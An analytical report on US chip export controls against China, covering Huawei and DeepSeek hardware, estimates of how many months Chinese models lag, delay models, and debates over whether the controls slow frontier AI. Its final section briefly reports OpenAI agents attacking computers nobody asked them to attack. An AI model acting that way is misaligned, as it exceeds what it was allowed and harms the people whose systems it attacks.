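Chinese companies began developing AI chips before the October 2022 rule. Huawei decided to develop one in 2017. China's national chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. The Five-Year Plans that began in 2016 and 2021 both made technological self-reliance a national priority (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). By the summer of 2022, SMIC had made a simple 7-nanometer chip, and the start-up Biren had announced the BR100, allegedly the fastest AI chip in the world at the time.

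The gap in chip speed also narrowed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best foreign chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only about three times as fast when Huawei had the 910C and Nvidia the B200. However, TSMC made the BR100 and many of the 910C's dies, so the narrowing partly reflects how good Chinese designs were when they could be made in a Taiwanese factory.

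Chinese investment in chipmaking grew faster after 2022. The Big Fund's third round raised 344 billion yuan in May 2024, 69% more than the second round. The second had raised 47% more than the first. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024. Jin and colleagues cite research suggesting that the restrictions encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. Some of this was a delayed response to earlier US restrictions, which put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

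Recent revenue is harder to interpret. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes progress toward self-sufficiency to both tighter US controls and strong demand. It reports that CXMT's revenue rose 613% in a year. But memory prices had soared worldwide, so CXMT would have gained even without the controls.

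The argument that controls speed up self-sufficiency is strongest for limits on finished chips. If a Chinese company cannot buy an H100, it has a reason to buy Huawei's Ascend and help fix its software, and the sale gives Huawei money to invest. Limits on chipmaking machines and memory give Chinese suppliers a similar incentive but also make it harder for Huawei to fill Ascend orders. Patel and colleagues estimated that, with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can slow but not stop this effort.

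Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips, and both supporters and critics of the controls cite this to support their case. Critics say Beijing no longer trusts American suppliers and is giving Huawei a captive market. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Supporters reply that Beijing would favor Chinese chips whatever the United States did. The Institute for Progress (IFP) takes this view and argues that American sales would add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

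McGuire offered a third explanation in December 2025, that China had refused the H20 to get permission for something better. China later got permission for the H200 but kept most of those chips out. If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, Beijing was forgoing the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. Beijing could still be bargaining for Blackwell chips, but given how much computing power it was giving up, a real preference for domestic chips now seems more likely. Keeping the H200s out does not show whether the American controls caused that preference.

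Huawei would probably have lost few sales in 2026 if Nvidia had sold more chips to China. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chipmakers raised prices by 20 to 50% in September as memory became more expensive, Popa reports, and Chinese designers could not get enough memory to increase production. Huawei could lose more sales later in the decade if CXMT makes enough HBM for Huawei to need more customers.

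## How far behind are Chinese models, and how much of the gap comes from chips?

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models were three to ten months behind the best publicly available American models, depending on the test. A chip shortage explains part of that lag. American companies also have more money and more paying users, while Chinese companies have caught up partly by learning from American models. Nobody has managed to measure these effects separately.

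### The lag in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most recent comparison between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and proprietary ones. Raschka used scores from the Progress Index, which is run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis and puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first proprietary model on public sale that had matched its score, and counted the days between the two releases.

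On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Two other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from the evaluator METR, which tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours they would take a skilled human. Closed models were doubling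 their task length every 5.5 months, so that lag means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could.

All three estimates compare open models with closed ones. That is close to comparing China with the United States, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese and the leading closed models are American. But some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly in January 2026 and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four months.

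The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek estimated the lag at three to six months in its technical report.

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI used some private tests, which probably explains part of that disagreement. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. The lag also varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best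 open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks but only matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with proprietary models, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open with closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open with closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
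| Barry | Open with closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese with American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier, spring 2026 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Some estimates give the gap in points or percentages, which are harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. On September 1, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's main index were closed and the next four were open, and Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader.

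A gap measured in points jumps whenever an American company releases a better model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the record on Epoch AI's index rose from 169 to 174 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Epoch AI's average gap of eight points corresponds to about four months, so the five-point rise added roughly two and a half months of progress to the American lead in a day. Raschka's figure for Kimi's lag didn't jump, because Kimi still matched the same older Claude model.

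Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ greatly in how useful they are for work. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, averaging 94.1 on four benchmarks to GPT-4o's 95.5. Yet it judged that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3 a month later, saw little economically valuable use. Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so by the time an open model can do a task cheaply, many of the highest-paying customers have moved on to harder ones.

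None of these methods covers models that companies have not released. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one as soon as it is ready. A measured lag of three months would be a real lag of six. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so outsiders can't correct for this by adding a few months to every estimate.

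### Who has the computing power

The United States had about 75% of the AI computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' March 2025 dataset, and China had 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they believe it is broadly representative. Bogaart and colleagues report a newer Epoch AI estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The two estimates use different methods, so the lower figure for China doesn't necessarily mean its share fell.

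Other writers use similar ratios. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang gives a ratio of about seven to one and puts the American lead at six to nine months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives nine to one.

These shares mostly reflect where chips are located, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. If these rented chips make up 23% of China's computing power, as the Institute for Progress estimated, and Epoch AI's 10% counts only chips inside China, then Chinese companies use about 13% of the world total. Smuggled chips make this estimate more uncertain.

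National totals are also a poor guide to what one developer can do. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI 5 to 10%, while DeepSeek has barely 1%. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could have five times China's computing power but lead by only a few months because both countries' chips are divided among many rival companies and other uses. If China concentrated its chips in one project, that project could have more computing power than some leading American developers.

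The size of China's data centers gives little sign of such a project yet. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the country's largest. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI servers but has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. They expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

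### What DeepSeek V3 cost

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released V3 in December 2024. People have cited it ever since as evidence that a good model needs few chips. DeepSeek's technical report says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rule. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously.

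Nearly all of that, 2.664 million GPU-hours, went to pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Extending V3 to handle long documents took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The $2 hourly rate was realistic, since H100s rented for about that much on one-year contracts at the time. But DeepSeek owned its chips, and 2,048 of them at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, not counting networking or buildings.

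DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries and data. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, which is more than 20 times the number it used for V3. A company needs the extra chips to find out which methods work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments rather than the final training runs of models it released.

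Even so, V3 took little compute to train for its quality. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 11 times as many GPU-hours. It also took about 11 times as many operations, 3.8 × 10²⁵ compared with 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek's H800s therefore did about as much useful work per hour as Meta's H100s, and most of the saving came from V3 needing less arithmetic.

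### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

V3 needs less arithmetic because it is a "mixture of experts". It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token uses eight of them, chosen by the model, plus one more that every token uses. The drawback is that the experts are on different GPUs, which have to send tokens back and forth constantly. The H800 is poorly suited to this because its links to other GPUs in the same server are slowed.

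DeepSeek's engineers dealt with the traffic in several ways:

- They avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits every layer across the GPUs in a server and makes them exchange results several times per layer. They divided the model into 16 groups of layers instead, and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.
- They let each token go to no more than four servers. A token crosses the slower network to a server once, and the links inside that server pass it on to the right GPUs.
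- They scheduled the work so that a GPU calculates on one batch of data while it sends another. By DeepSeek's account, the exchanges between servers would otherwise have taken about as long as the calculations.
- They set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.
- They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and sent tokens to the experts in that form, which halves the data compared with 16 bits.

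Only some of these design choices were a response to export controls. The engineers later wrote that they avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's limited links. The four-server limit mainly addressed the network between servers, which the 2022 rule had not slowed, and 8-bit arithmetic would have saved money on an H100 too. Using 15% of the processing units to handle traffic did reduce the computing power available for calculations.

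DeepSeek also made V3 cheaper to run by using a method called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model holds in memory about the earlier part of a conversation. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A 100,000-token conversation would take up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, so the same GPU can serve more people at once.

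V3 is weak evidence about how a company would cope with too little processing power. The H800 ran AI calculations as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek could buy it legally until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers showed that they could work around slow links between 2,048 chips. The later rules limited how much processing power Chinese companies could buy, and clever scheduling can't make up for that shortage in the same way.

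### DeepSeek after V3

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It trained the model mainly by having V3 attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct answers. The company later reported that this training used 512 H800s and cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and Raschka's method gives the same lag. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have since had shorter lags at release, of 95 and 64 days.

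DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. Its main new feature was a way to process long documents without comparing every token with every earlier one. The model first uses a small amount of compute to find the 2,048 most relevant tokens, then examines only those closely. DeepSeek acknowledged in the technical report that V3.2 had less world knowledge than leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute, and said it planned to use more.

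DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, after its failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operations rule. That is almost three times the total for V3, which came out 16 months earlier. Training compute would have grown more than sixfold over those 16 months at the fourfold yearly rate that Pilz and colleagues measured for notable models. DeepSeek again put much of its effort into efficiency. It reported that, with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier text.

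Other Chinese researchers have moved in the same direction. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese AI researchers put relatively more emphasis on areas such as compressing models and running them efficiently.

### What Chinese developers say limits them

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But he also estimated that Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and that getting less out of their data doubled that again.

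In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI put a massive amount of computing power into next-generation research, while Alibaba was "stretched thin" and used most of its own just to meet demand. He estimated at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

Growth in customer use can sharply reduce the computing power a company has left for research. A hypothetical company with 10,000 GPUs has 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. If it uses 60% of them to serve customers, it has 35 million left, enough for about 1,250 experiments that each take 1% of the computing power used to train V3. If customer use rises by a third, to 80% of the total, the company can run only about 630 experiments, half as many. Parrack makes the same point from the American side, saying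 that more computing power lets a company run more experiments in parallel.

Some companies have had to turn away business. For almost three weeks in February 2025, DeepSeek didn't let customers add money to their accounts because it was short of servers. When it released V4, it said a shortage of high-end computing power severely limited how many requests V4 Pro could handle. It expected to cut the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume. Tencent said in November 2025 that it would invest less that year than planned because AI chips were in short supply, and that the shortage was holding back its cloud revenue.

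DeepSeek and Tencent were admitting to customers and investors that they could not meet demand, which is embarrassing and bad for business. That makes their remarks more credible, although executives may prefer to blame American rules rather than their own decisions. The remarks are more convincing about serving users than about research, because customers could see the limits for themselves.

### Chips, money and learning from American models

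Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it competes with Chinese developers and supports tight controls, but computing power clearly matters. It is much harder to say how much of the present gap would remain if China could buy any chip it wanted.

Part of the gap would remain without export controls because Chinese companies have less money to spend. Private AI investment in the United States was 23.1 times China's in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted by *US vs China*, a website that collects data on the two countries. That figure leaves out Chinese state funding, but the difference is still very large. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and it lists both capital and computing power among the things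 Chinese AI companies lack. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought more chips, but probably still far fewer than American companies.

Talent and computing power are hard to separate. Wang argues that Chinese researchers move to the United States both for high salaries, which American companies' revenue pays for, and for more computing power. A chip shortage in China could therefore show up in the data as a shortage of talent. Fewer may now be moving, since Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* that the Stanford index found the movement of AI experts to the United States slowing to a trickle.

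Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that lacks the chips to serve many users gets less of this feedback.

Other factors narrow the gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capabilities into those it develops from its own chips, talent and data and those it derives from the United States. China gains the second group through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and American companies may be able to stop it.

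In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4. They could still matter, because developers use such examples in the last stages of training, where a small number of good ones can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

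### Why nobody has a clean answer

The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because they applied to every Chinese company at once, leaving no unaffected Chinese group for comparison. They also began weeks before ChatGPT started a worldwide boom in AI investment, so changes since then can't be attributed to the controls alone. On one ranking that *US vs China* quotes from Stanford, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from at least 17.5 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 in March 2026. Without the controls, the gap might have closed completely or ended up about the same.

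American companies can buy any chip, so their open-weight models offer a rough comparison. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, so having plenty of chips is evidently not enough to keep up with the frontier. But this is only one model, and Amazon may have had reasons not to release its best work.

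A simple calculation gives a sense of how large the effect of chips could be. If two countries differ only in computing power, then

lag in years = log(R) ÷ log(G)

where R is the ratio of their computing power and G is how many times more the frontier's effective computing power grows to each year. Training compute grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a further 2.8 times a year, so G is about 11. With R at seven, the lag comes to almost ten months.

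That is about as long as the longest measured lag and more than three times Raschka's. Lambert, too, was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. Chinese companies may be making up the difference through distillation and published research, or the tests may miss some of the American lead.

The same formula gives a crude estimate of the controls' effect. China bought roughly a fifth of Nvidia's data-center chips before the October 2023 rule. If it now had a fifth of the world's computing power instead of a tenth, and other countries' shares shrank in proportion, R would be about 3.2 and the lag just under six months. On these assumptions, the controls added about four months to the lag. The true effect could be smaller, since the huge growth in American spending would probably have reduced China's share anyway. It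 could also be larger if China also loses talent and user feedback because of a chip shortage.

Jin and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, but they measure developer activity rather than model quality. They counted how often developers copied public software projects related to language models. Around major US policy events, the weekly number rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference is consistent with the controls pushing Chinese developers toward open models, but they present it as an association because other things changed at the same time.

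Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But as Parekh points out, the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month, November 2026. If the lag grows over the next year, researchers will still have trouble telling which of the three crackdowns caused it.

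## Do chip controls slow frontier AI development?

Chip controls probably set Chinese developers back by several months, but they do little to slow frontier AI development, because American companies build the most advanced models and the controls don't restrict which chips they can buy. The controls may even speed up frontier development slightly by leaving more chips for those companies.

Arguments about the controls often confuse slowing China with slowing frontier development as a whole. If a rule delays Chinese companies by six months and American companies carry on as before, the United States has a bigger lead, but the first very powerful system arrives on the same date. That is a success for a government that mainly fears China building such a system first, but one that mainly fears the technology itself gains little unless American companies use the lead to slow down.

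### A simple model of delay

The formula behind the earlier estimate of China's lag works for any shortage of chips:

delay in years = log(R) ÷ log(G)

R, the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's, is the shortfall, and G is again the leader's yearly growth.

Suppose a Chinese company always has a tenth of its American rival's computing power, and both grow fourfold a year. The Chinese company has 0.4 times the American company's starting amount after one year and 1.6 times after two. It matches that starting amount after about 1.7 years, so it stays about 1.7 years behind.

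Better algorithms shorten the delay. If they triple what the same chips can do each year, effective computing power grows twelvefold a year instead of fourfold, and the Chinese company's delay falls to about 0.9 years.

| Shortfall | Delay if only computing power grows (4× a year) | Delay if algorithms improve too (12× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5× | 14 months | 8 months |
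| 10× | 20 months | 11 months |
| 20× | 26 months | 14 months |

At twelvefold annual growth, the US government would have to halve China's remaining computing power for each additional 3.3 months of delay.

The delay stays the same only if Chinese and American computing power grow equally fast. If China's grew threefold a year while America's grew fourfold, the delay would lengthen by about 1.4 months each year. If China's only doubled, the delay would lengthen by 3.3 months each year. A control that limits growth for a decade therefore causes a longer delay than one that removes a batch of chips once.

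### What the model leaves out

In the model, each side discovers everything for itself. In practice, a follower can read published methods and train on a rival's outputs, and so avoid many of the leader's failed experiments. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any costly capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months. On that estimate, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget could match today's frontier in about a year without increasing its budget.

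More efficient methods also help the leading AI developers. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, argued with two colleagues in 2023 that a more efficient method lets more organizations reach a given level of capability, while those with the most chips use it to reach a new level first. A developer that only copies others' methods can stay close to the leader but can't overtake it.

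The model also assumes that a company can use all its chips to develop its next AI system. Suppose one company has 200 units of computing power and another has 100, and each needs 50 to serve its customers. The first has 150 units left for research and training and the second has 50, so the first has three times as much for development, though only twice as much in total.

The model also fits individual companies poorly. Google has about 15 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, according to the AI Futures Project's figures, which implies a 13-month delay in the faster version of the model. The US government put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Copying may explain the difference, or the model may be too crude.

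Controls also take time to work, because companies keep using the chips they have. If a Chinese company with as many chips as its American rivals could buy no more, it would be about seven months behind after one year and 13 months behind after two. DeepSeek released V3 14 months after the United States banned exports to China of the H800 chips used to train it, so V3 was an early test of the controls.

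### The case for controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made an influential case for controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published just after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He argued that efficient training does not reduce the need for chips. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, but said that companies spend the same amount, or more, to train a better model.

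Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought that if the United States and its allies were the only ones with that many chips, they could use their AI to build better AI and perhaps turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If China had them too, it might pull ahead, since it has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. He said he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance but did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

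Some of Amodei's argument now looks wrong. He wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be worth about $16 billion at $25,000 each. Epoch AI also estimates that these chips made up a third of China's computing power. If so, China already had about two million H100 equivalents, the "millions of chips" that Amodei hoped to deny it.

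His argument is stronger as a claim about relative rather than absolute numbers of chips. Nvidia is on course to ship the equivalent of more than 22 million H100s in 2026, so two million is a smaller share of the world's supply than it would have been in early 2025. China's chips are also divided among many companies.

Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at the think tank CSIS, explained in October 2022 that the first rule restricted AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and the parts for making those machines. A rule that covered only finished chips would have left China free to build its own. Allen described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill".

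The best reply to Allen is that a government that sees such an intent behind the controls will spend almost anything to escape them. Restricted goods have also got through each layer of the controls, as Huawei's use of foreign-made processors and memory shows. Allen's later work for CSIS concluded more modestly that controls can slow China's chip industry but not stop it.

### The best model or the most users

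Heim defended controls on different grounds. Writing for RAND in May 2025, he expected Chinese companies to keep producing models close to the best American ones, but thought America's real advantage was its total computing power, which determines how many people and businesses can use AI and how many AI agents can work at once.

Suppose one country has 100 units of computing power, another has 10, and training a top model takes two. Both can train the model, but the first then has 98 units left to run it and the second has eight. The first can therefore run about 12 times as many copies, even though the two models would perform equally well on a test.

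Economies and armies benefit from AI mostly through wide use, so chip controls could matter a great deal without delaying China's best model. Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier while DeepSeek and Tencent have said they lack the chips to meet demand, which fits this view.

Enforcement is the weak point of the controls. Weaker chips such as the H20 can run finished models well, and the November 2026 rule on remote access restricts running models less than training them. Controls may therefore be easiest to get around for widespread use of AI, which is also where they may matter most. Total chip supply still limits China, because it must import or make even the weaker chips, and its factories make few of them.

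### The case against controls

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the rules had given Chinese chipmakers more drive and more government support. A week later he told investors, "The question is not whether China will have AI. It already does." He thinks the open question is whether Chinese developers will use American chips. He estimates that half the world's AI researchers are in China, and the software they write for Nvidia's chips makes those chips more useful everywhere.

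In 2026 Huawei can sell about as many chips as it can make, so an extra Nvidia chip in China mostly adds to the country's computing power. This weakens Huang's argument, which would be strongest if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell. The Chinese government has also kept out most of the H200s that the US government approved, which suggests that dropping the controls would not bring back the market Huang describes. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, and Amodei would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

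David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said in June 2025 that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind. The next month he defended H20 sales, arguing that a ban would hand Huawei the entire Chinese market. He measures success in the AI race by how much of the world uses American chips and models.

Nvidia's market share is a flawed measure of America's lead in AI because the two can move in opposite directions. Chinese developers can use Nvidia chips to train their own models. A short lag is also consistent with chips making a difference, since even a tenfold shortfall causes a delay of only 11 months in the faster version of the delay model.

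Other critics expect the controls to produce innovation that leaves the United States worse off. The shift toward open models that Jin and colleagues observed in China may be an example. Researchers in both countries now use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The controls may therefore have both limited China's hardware and helped Chinese models become a foundation for other people's work.

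Jin and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the controls caused all of this. China's "Internet Plus" strategy was already promoting open and collaborative development in 2015, seven years before the first chip rule. A company that trails the leaders can gain users by giving its model away, even if it has enough chips.

A more technical objection is that the controls target the wrong bottleneck. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that chip controls assume AI improves mainly through larger pre-training runs. By early 2025, however, companies were getting much of their models' improvement from reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

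*METR Time Horizons* measures the change by the length of tasks that AI models can handle. For years that length grew three- to fourfold annually, about as fast as computing power. In 2024 and 2025 it doubled every three and a half months. After two years at that rate, models would handle tasks about ten times as long as on the old trend, without computing costs growing any faster.

Amodei had anticipated this objection. He argued that reasoning was cheap to improve only because companies had just begun working on it, and that the cost would soon rise beyond what most of them could afford. His reply is only partly convincing, since Chinese companies have continued to release strong reasoning models. But reasoning takes more computing power every time someone uses the model, so companies still need chips even if the bottleneck moves from training to use.

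### What happens to the world's frontier

The controls redirect some chips from China to American companies. If they cut China's share of the world's computing power from a fifth to a tenth, and everyone else's share grew in proportion, American companies would have 12.5% more computing power than without the controls. In the delay model, each frontier advance would then come about 17 days earlier, or a month earlier if algorithms do not improve.

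Chip controls could slow frontier AI development by reducing Nvidia's revenue, which would leave the company less to spend on designing its next chips. In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, or about 11% of Nvidia's annualized sales in autumn 2026. The real loss is smaller during a shortage because Nvidia can sell most of its chips to other customers. It would grow if supply overtook demand.

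Chinese efficiency research may matter more than either effect. Amodei expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods quickly. He wrote that frontier companies often find improvements that let them do about 1.2 times as much with the same computing power, and sometimes twice as much. If a chip shortage pushed a Chinese company to publish a 1.2-fold improvement that American companies had missed, the frontier would advance by almost four weeks, or by more than three months if the improvement were twofold.

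These effects are all small and uncertain, and the larger ones speed up frontier development. To slow it, a government would have to restrict the leading companies, most of which are American.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety research could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He believed that spending even an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead.

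American companies can delay the frontier only by the length of their lead before a rival catches up. If they are seven months ahead, they can stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14 before a rival moving at its usual pace draws level, and either delays the frontier by seven months. Current estimates put the lead over China at three to ten months, and by a crude estimate about four months of lead come from chip controls. Neither the whole lead nor the part from chip controls is enough for the year or two that Amodei wants.

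The time might be longer if Chinese companies also slowed down. They would have fewer new American models to learn from, and once they reached the frontier, they would have to make their own discoveries with fewer chips. The last step of Amodei's plan is for democratic governments to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, so the plan doesn't depend on Chinese companies slowing down on their own.

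Chips could be part of such an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty modeled on the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. An international agency would check whether each country regulates its most powerful AI properly, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. The controls would give countries a reason to accept inspections, but only if they wanted the chips badly enough. Beijing's refusal to admit hundreds of thousands of H200s suggests that China would demand a lot in return. Belfield expected institutions like these to take years or decades to build.

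It is also unclear whether a lead makes anyone more careful. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he made it, but Washington and Beijing did not take it up. Huang had come out against slowing down two days earlier. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed with President Trump that the priority was to win. The United States was ahead at the time, but people still used the race as a reason not to slow down.

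*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning giving up safety rules for speed. It argues that this can't work because AI capabilities spread within months, so a country permanently loses its protections for a temporary advantage. A government could accept this argument against weakening safety rules and still restrict chips. But the argument counts against expecting chip controls to produce a lead secure enough for companies to relax.

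A larger lead might make the race more dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if the United States came close to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI that powerful. American companies also compete with one another, and holding back China does not ease that pressure.

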